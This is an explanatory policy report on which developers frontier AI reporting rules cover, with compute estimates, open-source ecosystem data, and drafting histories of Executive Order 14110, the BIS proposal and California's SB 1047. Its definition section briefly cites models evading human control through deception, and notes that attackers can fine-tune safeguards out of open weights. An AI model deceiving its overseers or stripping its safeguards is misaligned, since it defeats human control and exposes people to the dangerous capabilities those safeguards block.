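# Which developers a frontier AI reporting rule covers, and how to keep the open-source ecosystem out of it

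## What a scope definition does and who makes up the open-source ecosystem

A reporting rule is a law or regulation that requires AI developers to give a government or the public information about their models, tests or safety incidents. Since 2023 several governments have written or proposed such rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Each rule contains a scope definition, often only a few lines long, that sets which models and developers it covers. MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation* points out that small drafting choices can decide whether a law applies to a handful of frontier companies or to nearly any business that modifies an AI system. Over-inclusion means covering developers the rule was not meant for, and under-inclusion means missing developers it was meant for.

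The duties are fairly uniform. A developer publishes a description of a new model, summarizes its safety tests, and tells an authority when something goes wrong. For example, California's SB 53, which the legal database AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that disclosure adds little burden for companies because they already produce much of the information for internal use. That is plausible for a company with a safety team, but much less so for someone who adapted a published model over a weekend and has no internal records to disclose. This is why the rule's scope matters so much to people who build on open models.

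### The parts of a scope definition

A scope definition first specifies the kind of model it covers. Recent US texts use the term "foundation model", meaning a model trained on broad data, built for general output and adaptable to many tasks. This definition excludes a very large weather model, however much it cost to train.

The next part of a scope definition is the quantity that triggers coverage. Bommasani and colleagues describe a threshold as a decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. The quantity can describe the developer (revenue, number of employees), the resources used to build the model (money, computing power), the model's abilities (scores on a test of finding software vulnerabilities, say) or its impact (number of business users). The researchers assess each candidate by when the developer first knows the number,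 how hard it is to measure, and whether an outsider can check it. Developers estimate computing power for their budgets before training starts, but test scores exist only once the model does, and user numbers only after release, which is too late for a duty about how to train. Outside checking matters because a company that alone decides whether a law covers it may decide that it does not. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI law that left this decision to companies and led to widespread "null compliance".

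The trigger can be relative to other models instead of a fixed number. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if its scores across a wide range of general benchmarks are at most a year behind the best available. This threshold moves with the field, so nobody has to amend it. But developers cannot know before training whether the rule will cover them, because that depends on what their competitors release.

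The definition also has to identify a person, which in a statute can mean a company, a university, a non-profit or a private individual. Who is covered depends just as much on the verb. A rule for whoever *trained* a model leaves out a website that hosts it, but a rule for whoever *makes it available* may cover that website. The definition also has to settle when duties begin, which can be when the model is planned, when training starts or ends, or when the model is released.

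Defining scope by territory is especially awkward for open models. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. In the year to August 2025, models made by unaffiliated users accounted for about 34% of downloads of recent models, and models made by international or online groups accounted for another 24%. More than half of the downloads were therefore of models whose makers had no identifiable country in the data.

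Last come the exemptions, for research, for small firms or for open release.

### Counting operations

Most existing rules base coverage on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule covers a model or its developer. US texts repeatedly use a threshold of 10^26 operations.

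A standard estimate needs only two numbers, the model's parameters (the values that training adjusts) and the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six is approximately the number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Running the token forward through the network takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

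Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, was then among the largest models with public weights. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the 10^26 threshold. To reach the threshold with the same model, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens, 2.6 times as many.

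Most downloaded models fall far below this threshold. Longpre and colleagues put the median downloaded model of 2025 at 406 million parameters, a thousandth of Llama's size, so it would need some 41,000 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. A large parameter count can also mislead, because a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token, and the estimate should count only those. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion at a time, so training it on one token takes about a thirteenth of the compute that Llama needs.

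The formula covers a single training run, so it leaves out failed runs, the compute used to generate artificial training data, and the compute used to train any larger model whose outputs went into that data. Bommasani and colleagues cite these omissions as one reason not to rely on training compute alone, and suggest that it works best as an easy first filter.

### Who builds open models

The term "open-source developer" covers people who do quite different things, and only some of them train models from scratch. Those who do include companies such as Meta, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models) and DeepSeek, non-profits such as EleutherAI, and university groups. They are the only part of the ecosystem that regularly pays for large training runs.

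A far larger group starts from somebody else's weights. Fine-tuners continue training an existing model on a smaller, specialized data set. The result is a derivative model, a term that covers any model made by modifying another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced how 1.86 million models on Hugging Face descend from one another. One IBM base model, Granite 3.1, had 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen were direct children, of which five were fine-tunes and the rest compressed copies, and only two of the eighteen had descendants of their own. Popular families are much bigger. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March 2026, and a later Hugging Face report, which Constellation Research quotes, put the figure at 151,448, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day.

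Other people change a model with little or no training. Quantizers store its parameters at lower precision so that it fits on cheaper machines. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that mainly repackage models in this way, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Mergers combine the parameters of several models, sometimes choosing little more than the proportions, and *Model Merging* (2026) notes that they can do this on consumer hardware. *Model Merging* also reports that merges make up roughly 30% of the models on one Hugging Face leaderboard, but Longpre and colleagues found that they accounted for only 1.3% of downloads in 2025. The leaderboard figure probably reflects what people enter in competitions more than what they use.

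Distillers train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one to give it similar abilities. A distilled model may contain none of the larger model's weights, so a definition of "derivative" based only on weights would not cover it.

Hosting sites store and distribute open-source models, data and code. Hugging Face had 13 million users in 2025, and by July 2026 it hosted 2.9 million model repositories, according to *modelDNA* (2026). The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites a count of over 5 million AI-related projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in late 2025, up from a million in 2020. Library maintainers write the software that other people use to train and run models. Individual contributors add code, data or corrections to shared projects. Some of these projects have hundreds of participants across many institutions, so it is not obvious who counts as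 "the developer" of the resulting model or who would sign its report.

Companies no longer dominate the open-source ecosystem, at least by downloads. In a sample of the most-downloaded models, Longpre and colleagues found that companies accounted for 37% of downloads in 2025, compared with 69% up to 2022. Individual users accounted for 39%, community groups 10%, universities 9% and non-profits 5%. Downloads are an imperfect proxy for use, and these figures credit downloads of a repackaged Qwen model to whoever repackaged it. Still, a definition that covers everyone who modifies a model would mostly cover developers that aren't companies.

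It would also rest on poor records. Hugging Face's record of who fine-tuned whose model depends almost entirely on what uploaders declare, according to *modelDNA*. Even prominent cases can stay unsettled. In July 2025 an anonymous group published statistical evidence that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from one of Alibaba's, but Huawei denied it and no neutral party was able to repeat the analysis. Derivatives also tend to be less fully documented than the models they come from. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's model card, the page that describes a model, is on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derivatives have cards containing a phrase like "automatically generated".

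### Open weights and open source

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, whatever else the developer withholds. Open source is a stricter idea, borrowed from software, where it means the freedom to use, study, modify and share a program for any purpose. Programmers normally change software by editing its source code, but according to the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, nobody had a clear answer when asked for the equivalent in an AI system. The organization settled on a definition in 2024. It requires developers to disclose the complete training code and enough information about the training data for others to understand and recreate the system, as summarized in Tech Policy Press' *'Open-Washing' Is Everywhere in AI. Four Criteria Cut Through It*.

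Companies often use the term "open source" more loosely. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) notes that industry developers call open-weight models open source even when the license restricts commercial use. Governments don't agree on the term either. Singapore's framework calls for the data and code needed to retrain the model from scratch, while a US bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, mentioned open-source models without defining them.

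The gap between the two terms has widened. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. An exemption for "open-source models" in the strict sense would therefore leave out much of what people download. In the loose sense, it would cover models that carry substantial restrictions and don't disclose their training data.

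### Five ways to reach the wrong developer

A fixed compute threshold covers more developers as computing gets cheaper. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the 10^26 threshold as supposed to rise over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems, but someone has to raise it. If the price of an operation halved every two years, a training run at an unchanged threshold would cost a thirty-second of its original price after ten years, and well-funded universities might reach it. A fixed threshold can also miss dangerous models, because better training methods let developers build them with less compute.

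The second route is inheritance, which happens when the definition counts all the computation that ever went into a model's weights. Training a model of Llama 405B's size on another billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^21 operations, less than 0.01% of the original run. But if the base model used 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the fine-tuned model would be above the threshold. Merging two models trained with 6 × 10^25 operations each would also produce a covered model, even though nobody trained the merged model. The case for some downstream duties is serious, since modifying a model can remove its safety features. However, *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) warns that people who modify a model may disable those features unintentionally or lack the access they would need to reduce its risks, and that bringing in many more entities could lower the quality of work that takes expertise.

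"Person" can also include private individuals. A proposal from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), part of the Commerce Department, covered individual citizens and permanent residents, and the law firm Winston & Strawn read it as extending to academic institutions and research centers. A high compute threshold makes this harmless, but only as long as no individual can cross it.

The same proposal would also have required anyone planning a listed activity within the next six months to notify the Bureau, according to another law firm, Baker Botts. Early notice is useful because a government that hears of a model only at release has no chance to prepare. But plans are easy to make, and volunteer projects in particular announce training runs they never manage to fund. Outsiders can also check whether training has begun far more easily than whether someone intends to begin it.

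The fifth route is through affiliates, which are companies that control a developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it. Rules with a revenue test often add up the revenue of the whole group, so that a rich company cannot escape the rule by training its models in a small subsidiary. A small research lab inside a large industrial group is then treated as having the whole group's revenue. How far this reaches depends on how the rule defines "control". An ordinary minority investor would not normally make a startup its affiliate, but an investor with the power to direct the startup might.

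### Sparing the small and exempting the open

People debating these definitions often confuse two aims. The first is to exempt small developers, whether or not they publish their weights. The second is to exempt open releases, whatever the developer's size. The confusion probably arises because a volunteer group that publishes a small model benefits from both. A startup with a closed model benefits only from the first, and Meta or Alibaba only from the second.

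The case for exempting open release at any scale is that outsiders can examine the weights, and that a publisher often cannot see how people use a model after downloading it. Both points are true, but they address only part of what reporting rules are for. Outsiders cannot learn from the weights what the developer's own tests found or what went wrong inside the company, and the decline in data disclosure suggests that publishing weights does not lead to other kinds of transparency.

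An exemption also changes what developers choose to release. Qiu and colleagues model a developer that picks a degree of openness ω between 0 (no release) and 1 (everything public), while a regulator sets the level θ at which a model counts as open. The developer's costs are

α₀ω + cα₁(1 − ω) + p, where p applies only if ω is below θ

Here α₀ is the model's initial performance, α₁ its performance after another firm has fine-tuned it, c the cost of running it and p the burden of regulation. Because p disappears when ω reaches θ, the developer's best choice is sometimes to set ω at exactly θ, the minimum openness the law requires. This formal model is a deliberate simplification that puts openness on a single scale, but the incentive is plausible. If a definition requires only downloadable weights, developers will tend to release the weights and nothing more.

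The exemption makes little difference to most of the people described above. Fine-tuners, quantizers and library maintainers use far fewer than 10^26 operations, so a rule that counts only the compute a developer has itself used excludes them even without the exemption. The exemption matters to the few organizations that train at the threshold and publish the resulting models.

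## The first US reporting rule, 2023 to 2025: a computing threshold applied to every US person

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, was the US government's first attempt to make frontier developers report to it. Most of the order assigned work to federal agencies, but section 4.2 also covered private developers (Federal Register, 2023). It directed the Secretary of Commerce to start requiring reports within 90 days from companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models" or showing an intent to. These companies had to describe their current and planned training, identify who owned and held the weights, explain how they protected them, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws.

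A second duty concerned computing clusters, the linked machines on which developers train models. It applied to individuals and other organizations as well as companies, but required much less information, only each cluster's existence, location and computing power.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about industries that matter to national defense. The order limited the duty to report on models to companies, but the Act did not require this, because it allows the government to demand reports from "any person". The agency that later drafted the detailed rule dropped the limit.

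### Dual-use foundation models and removable safeguards

The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, generally with self-supervision (learning from the data itself instead of from human labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters, and has a wide range of uses. The model must also perform very well, or be easy to modify to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

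Under the last sentence of the definition, a model still counts even if its developer supplies it with technical safeguards meant to stop users from reaching the dangerous capabilities. Together with the words about easy modification, this means a model is judged by what it could do once somebody has stripped out its refusals. This applies to all models but matters more for open ones. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), explains that attackers can fine-tune the safeguards out of an open model and then distribute the result freely. Users get around the safeguards of closed models too, but the developer can at least watch for this and cut off access.

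The parameter count became a less reliable measure of capability as smaller models improved. NTIA points out that Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, beat the older Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks, though only the older model was large enough to meet the definition.

In practice, reporting depended on how much computation was used to train a model, so nobody had to decide whether the model was dangerous enough to qualify. The order directed Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting and supplied temporary ones until it did. The temporary conditions covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA or proteins.

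### From a survey to a standing rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline. It went to companies that BIS had identified as developing or planning such models, so there was little question about who had to report. In September, BIS proposed in the Federal Register (2024) to replace the survey with a standing rule requiring quarterly reports, under which developers would have to work out for themselves whether they were covered.

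The proposal put the reporting duty on every "covered U.S. person". The term included citizens, permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and any entity organized under US law, along with its foreign branches. The law firm Winston & Strawn noticed that the text doesn't mention subsidiaries. A US company's separately incorporated foreign subsidiary arguably would not have had to report.

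The draft also defines "company" to include "any other organized group of persons", and gives academic institutions and research centers as examples. This suggests that BIS had volunteer collectives in mind. However, the main duty falls on covered U.S. persons, and an unincorporated group may not be an entity "organized under the laws of the United States". If it isn't, its American members are still covered individually, which is probably worse for them.

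A covered person had to notify BIS of two "applicable activities": conducting an AI training run of more than 10^26 operations, and acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a sufficiently powerful cluster. Planning to do either within six months also counted. The training trigger applied to "any AI model", so a weather model trained above that threshold would have required a notice even though it is not a foundation model. The definition of a dual-use foundation model affected only the questions BIS would ask afterwards.

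The procedure went as follows:

1. The developer emails BIS by the quarterly deadline (April 15, July 15, October 15 or January 15). A notice due on April 15 lists everything planned up to October 15.
2. BIS sends questions, which must cover the topics in the order but may go beyond them. The developer has 30 calendar days to answer.
3. If a notice or an answer is incomplete, the developer has 14 days to resubmit it. Answers to follow-up questions are due in seven days, though the developer can ask for more time.
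4. For each of the next seven quarters, a developer with nothing new to report sends an email to confirm this.

Under the last step, announcing a plan creates a small but long-lasting obligation. If a startup told BIS in April that it intended to train a very large model, and its investors pulled out in May, it would still have to send seven quarterly emails, the last of them 21 months after its notice.

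### What changed between the order and the proposal

| | Executive Order 14110 | BIS proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports on models | Companies | Any covered U.S. person, including individuals |
| Model trigger | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Conducting or planning a training run of more than 10^26 operations |
| Biological-sequence models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
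| Who reports on clusters | Companies, individuals and other entities | Any covered U.S. person |
| Cluster trigger | 10^20 operations per second, links above 100 Gbit/s, a single data center | More than 10^20 operations per second, links above 300 Gbit/s |

The change in the model trigger helped open-source developers, although it attracted little notice. The order's temporary condition depends on the computing power used to train a model, so the original developer's compute could count toward a fine-tuner's total. The proposal applies to a person who conducts a training run above the threshold. Its definition of training includes fine-tuning, but a fine-tuner who spends 10^21 operations has not conducted a run of 10^26, however much compute the original developer used. People who merge or host models mostly don't conduct training runs at all.

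The same wording could let a lab avoid reporting a model whose total training computation exceeds the threshold. A lab might use 9 × 10^25 operations for a model's main training and another 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and feedback. The total is 1.4 × 10^26, but the lab could argue that these are two runs and that neither crosses the threshold. BIS defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data, but did not explain when one process ends and the next begins.

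BIS left the lower threshold for biological models out of the text of the rule. In the proposal's introduction, it promised a separate survey for models trained with more than 10^23 operations, primarily on biological sequences. The proposed rule would therefore have covered these models only if they reached the general threshold, which is a thousand times higher.

The cluster trigger is a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second for AI training, "without sparsity", meaning that owners ignore the faster speeds that chips reach by skipping zeros. The machines also have to be "transitively connected", so if one machine links to a second and the second to a third, all three belong to the same cluster. The standard training chip of 2024, Nvidia's H100, performs about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. Reaching the threshold would take about 100,000 of them, costing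 about $2.5 billion at roughly $25,000 each. At 8-bit precision the chip is twice as fast, so 50,000 would be enough. The proposal does not specify the precision, which is an odd omission because it changes the number of chips needed by a factor of two.

BIS raised the networking speed in the cluster trigger from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which narrowed it to machines with the fast links that large training runs need. It also dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data center, so the trigger now covered clusters spread over several buildings. The cluster threshold roughly matches the threshold for training runs. A cluster with a maximum speed of exactly 10^20 operations per second would finish a run of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under 12 days, if it ran at full speed, and in about a month at a more realistic 40%.

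### How many would report

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", and that reporting would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. It believed the rule would affect no small businesses, small non-profits or small towns, so it certified that the rule would have no significant impact on small entities. This meant it didn't have to analyze that impact further. BIS expected the rule to cover more people as AI developed, but thought updates to the thresholds might keep the number down.

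Industry groups disputed BIS's estimate of the hours reporting would take. The Software & Information Industry Association, or SIIA (2024), divided 5,000 hours by 15 companies to get about 333 hours each, and told BIS that its members' experience pointed to considerably more. It was especially worried about startups. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) uses the same division and calls 333 hours a maximum, but that figure assumes a full 15 respondents. With only five, the same total comes to 1,000 hours each. Neither group gave its own estimate, but the Chamber's list of the teams that would have to contribute (computing, modeling, testing, sales forecasting and legal) makes it plausible that BIS's estimate was too low. SIIA asked for reports once or twice a year, and the Chamber asked for one a year.

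The reporting costs are still small compared with the cost of the training run that triggers them. At 40% of an H100's maximum speed, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours, or around 140 million dollars at two dollars an hour. If staff time costs 200 dollars an hour, then 333 hours cost about 67,000 dollars, or a twentieth of one percent of the run. Even if BIS underestimated the hours tenfold, the share would be only about half a percent. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), which supports the rule, likewise calls the costs minimal relative to those of developing large models. This comparison doesn't apply to someone who never conducts such a run and only wants to find out whether the rule covers them.

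### The open-source objections

The Center for Data Innovation, part of a technology policy think tank, argued in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* that computing power is a poor measure of risk, because a model trained with less of it can perform better and be more dangerous than a larger one. It wanted BIS to cover models according to their performance instead. The Center also argued that open projects often have no clear owner, so a duty to report on the "ownership and possession" of weights would burden contributors who work informally and across borders, and discourage them from taking part.

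The Llama comparison shows that the first complaint has a factual basis, but the proposed remedy, a performance threshold, fits badly with a rule that requires six months' notice, because test scores are available only after training. The remedy would also worsen the problem raised in the second complaint, because it would cover small models that perform unusually well, and these are more likely to come from small teams than models above 10^26 operations are. If BIS had accepted the Center's first proposal, the relief for open projects in the second proposal would have become much more urgent.

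Open-source organizations commented too, including Hugging Face and Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla described a US software developer who contributes in their free time to a large open project that eventually passes the thresholds. This person has no control over the project and may not know who started it, where the founders live or what they plan. Mozilla asked BIS to clarify, ideally together with the Open Source Initiative, what such a contributor would have to report.

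Someone who fixes a bug or cleans a data set probably has no duty to report, because that is not "conducting" a training run. But BIS didn't define the verb, so harder cases are unclear. If 200 volunteers each lend computers to the same run, all of them might be conducting it, or only the person who starts the job. The draft defines "knowledge" by pointing to the export control regulations, but never uses the word in any of the duties. Limiting the duty to people who knowingly direct a run would have settled Mozilla's example.

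Mozilla also asked when an idea for a model becomes a plan that must be reported. A startup may discuss a huge model early on, or have a detailed proposal but no money to carry it out, and the proposed rule gives no way to tell whether it must report either. This uncertainty matters little to a large laboratory, which books its computing power well ahead, but it matters more to projects that still have to find sponsors. Third, Mozilla asked BIS to review the thresholds at least every six months, whereas the proposed rule provided for updates only "as appropriate".

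SIIA also noted that training compute can be calculated in several ways, and it wanted BIS to adopt the principles that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, had agreed on. The proposal contains only one counting rule, that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Two developers with identical projects could therefore reach different totals, and near the threshold only one of them might report.

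Some supporters wanted the rule to reach further. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, asked for any unforeseen dangerous capability to be reported within a week. It also proposed a registry of large collections of advanced chips, reports from chip makers on large sales, and identity checks on US customers who rent substantial computing power. Depending on what "substantial" meant, those checks could have applied to university groups and open projects far below 10^26 operations. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* suggests letting company staff and outsiders report voluntarily, to get more information without new duties.

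### Which open projects could have met a trigger

Hardly any US person could perform the 10^26 operations that triggered the duty to report a model. A hobbyist with one H100 would need more than 3,000 years of continuous work at full speed. A university with a thousand H100s would need three years at full speed, or about eight at realistic speeds, and its cluster would have a hundredth of the computing power that triggered the separate duty to report large clusters.

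BLOOM, an open language model that more than a thousand researchers built together and released in 2022, is the best real example of the project Mozilla described. They trained its 176 billion parameters on about 366 billion tokens, which took about 3.9 × 10^23 operations by the estimate in section 1, or 0.4% of the threshold. A project like this would have had to use about 250 times as much computing before any of its American contributors needed to work out who was conducting the run.

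Meta is the exception among US publishers of open weights, because Llama 3.1 405B used a little over a third of the threshold and a successor could easily have crossed it. In October 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that the company was training Llama 4 on more than 100,000 H100s, which is about the number needed to meet the cluster trigger. Meta certainly had the staff to report by email every quarter. The Chinese companies behind Qwen and DeepSeek would not have had to report, however large their models became, because they are not organized under US law.

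For a company like Meta, the Center for Data Innovation's point about ownership and possession is that the questions were badly chosen. Asking who possesses a model's weights and how the developer guards them is of little use once anyone can download them. BIS could have fixed this with a shorter questionnaire for published models, without changing who reports. The other questions, such as those on red-team results, make as much sense for an open model as for a closed one.

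The rule's broad definition of "person" made sense for non-profits and universities, because a large developer could otherwise have avoided reporting by choosing a different legal form. Including private individuals added nobody BIS could identify, and its own estimate counted only companies. Including them did give people without lawyers a reason to wonder whether a federal regulation applied to them, and Mozilla feared this would have a chilling effect. There is no evidence that it did, but the rule never took effect, so the fear is untested.

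The order's lower threshold for biological data was the only one of its thresholds that came within reach of open academic work. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organization in California, released Evo 2, a DNA model with open weights. It has 40 billion parameters and its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion DNA letters, so the standard estimate gives about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. That is about 2% of the general threshold but 22 times the biological one. A non-profit working with university scientists would therefore have been in scope on compute, and for a type of model that the government had particular reasons to ask about. Whether that is over-inclusion depends on how much one worries about biological design tools.

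### The NTIA report on open weights

The order also called for a study of models with widely available weights. NTIA delivered it in July 2024, six weeks before BIS published its proposal. After receiving 332 public comments, NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions.

NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against risk thresholds, and act if a model's added risks substantially outweighed its added benefits. Added (or "marginal") risk meant the risk from publishing the weights compared with what people could already do with closed models and other technology. Collecting evidence included encouraging disclosure and audits for both open and closed dual-use foundation models, and requiring them where appropriate.

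The NTIA report proposed testing the most advanced closed models to see what open models would soon be able to do. Open models tend to reach the abilities of the best closed ones after a delay, which NTIA calls the "policymaking runway". Officials have to use this delay to prepare, because no government can recall dangerous weights once they are published. On this view, most of the useful information about open models comes from a few large laboratories, and collecting reports from the many people who adapt published weights would add little.

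NTIA described operation counts, the measure BIS then used, as a rough first step for finding models that deserve more scrutiny, and warned that better algorithms and chips would gradually make any numerical threshold outdated. It listed nine other factors, including the quality of the training data, the number of users and the model's tested capabilities. That list is sensible for an agency deciding what to study, but a developer could not use it to tell whether a notice is due on April 15.

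### Revocation

BIS did treat open and closed models differently in a January 2025 export regulation, which covered the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations only if they were closed, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The exemption fit the rule's purpose, since requiring an export license for weights that anyone can download would achieve little. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that Commerce announced the regulation's rescission on May 13, 2025, and that officials had been told not to enforce it.

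By then President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110. He did so on January 20, 2025, his first day in office, through an order that the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identifies as Executive Order 14148. The Bureau of Industry and Security had not finalized its proposed reporting rule, and no final rule followed. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but left the Defense Production Act in place, so Commerce could in principle have continued under the Act alone. It didn't, and the January 2024 survey appears to be the only round of reports on models collected under section 4.2.

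## California's vetoed bill of 2024: training cost, fine-tuning and derivative models

While federal officials were turning Executive Order 14110 into a standing rule, California's legislature debated a bill that attached much heavier duties to the same threshold of 10^26 operations. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 on February 7, 2024. Legislators amended it ten times, and several of the amendments changed who it covered, mostly in response to people who publish open models or build on them. According to the bill-tracking site Plural, the Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on August 28, and the Senate agreed by 30 to 9 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

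The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) was mainly about safety. Its final version would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training, protect the model's weights, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

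The reporting duties were a smaller part of the bill. A developer had to send California's attorney general a statement of compliance within 30 days of first releasing a model or putting it to use, and another every year after that. In each statement, the developer had to assess what critical harms the model could cause and explain how the signing executive had checked the company's compliance. The developer also had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as a theft of weights or a failure of controls that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, and had to publish its safety protocol and audit reports, with redactions. A late report alone would not have led to a fine, because the attorney general could seek civil penalties from developers only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat.

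The bill defined "person" to include any "group of persons acting in concert", so a volunteer collective could itself be a developer. The federal proposal left this unclear.

### From similar performance to a price

The April 16 version of the bill defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with enough computing power that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model trained with that much in 2024. The second test was meant to keep the threshold from going out of date as training methods improved. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given performance every year, a model trained with about 6 × 10^24 operations would match the 2024 standard by 2028. That is a sixth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

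This clause worried open-source developers. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports concerns that it would come to cover smaller models over time. The clause was also hard to apply, because the bill referred to commonly used benchmarks without naming any, and the models it used for comparison did not yet exist. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on June 18, put the most advanced models of the time at roughly a tenth of the threshold.

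The early bill offered a "limited duty exemption" to developers who certified that their model would be no more capable than an existing model that was clearly safe. The blogger thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, thought this dealt very well with models that the definition covered by mistake. But developers had to certify under penalty of perjury, before training the model. A company with lawyers might accept that, but it is a lot to ask of a volunteer group. The California Chamber of Commerce called certifying before training a catch-22, since a developer can't test a model that it hasn't trained.

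In early June Wiener dropped the similar-performance clause and added a cost test. A covered model now had to take more than 10^26 operations *and* more than $100 million worth of computing to train. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said, according to Transformer's *Wiener*. The bill's sponsors, which in California are the outside organizations backing it, had already said in their explainer *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that models above the threshold would cost over $100 million to train, and the amendment made that cost a legal condition.

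The bill required developers to calculate training cost from the average market price of cloud computing when training began. A lab with its own cheap chips could not use its lower internal cost, and donated computing counted at full price. Even so, retraining BLOOM, which volunteers built in 2022, would have cost only about half a million dollars at 2024 prices.

| Version | Model trained from scratch | Fine-tuned copy of a covered model |
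|---|---|---|
| April 16 | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Always a derivative |
| June 5 | More than 10^26 operations and 100 million dollars | A new model if fine-tuning used over 25% of the original compute |
| June 20 | Same, but an agency could change the compute threshold from 2027 | A new covered model from 3 × 10^25 operations |
| Final (August) | Same | A new covered model from 3 × 10^25 operations, if they cost over 10 million dollars |

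### Who answers for a modified model

The April version of the bill treated every modified copy of a model as a derivative, however much training someone had added, and put the duties on the developer of the original. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* said that people who build on existing models would not have to do anything. This favored fine-tuners, but it made publishers of open weights responsible for what others did with those weights.

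The developer of a closed model usually lets customers fine-tune it only on the developer's own machines, where the developer can inspect the training data. Someone who downloads open weights can fine-tune them on their own computer. The publisher receives no record of this, can't correct the copy, and may not recognize the model under another name.

The April definition also left a gap for small models that were heavily retrained. Suppose a company had taken a small open model and trained it further with 10^27 operations. Under a literal reading, the result would have been a derivative, so the company would have had no duties. The small model's developer would have had none either, because the original model was far below the threshold.

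Still, there is a serious case for holding the publisher responsible for some modifications. Thezvi argued that if any fine-tuning ended the publisher's responsibility, open models would in effect have no rules, because a publisher could add safeguards that anyone can trivially remove. The publisher also knows that people will fine-tune its model, and is usually the only one with the money to test what happens when they do. But this argument supports testing before release more strongly than it supports making the publisher responsible for everything that happens afterwards.

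The June 5 version moved responsibility to a fine-tuner who used more than 25% of the original model's compute. Publishers had to tell fine-tuners enough to work out where that point lay. A percentage gives odd results for very large models, though. If the original took 10^27 operations, a fine-tuner could add 2 × 10^26, twice the threshold for a new model, and still have no duties. Later that month the bill switched to a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations, which a fine-tuner could apply without asking the publisher anything. (The European Union later chose a fraction for its own test of modifiers.)

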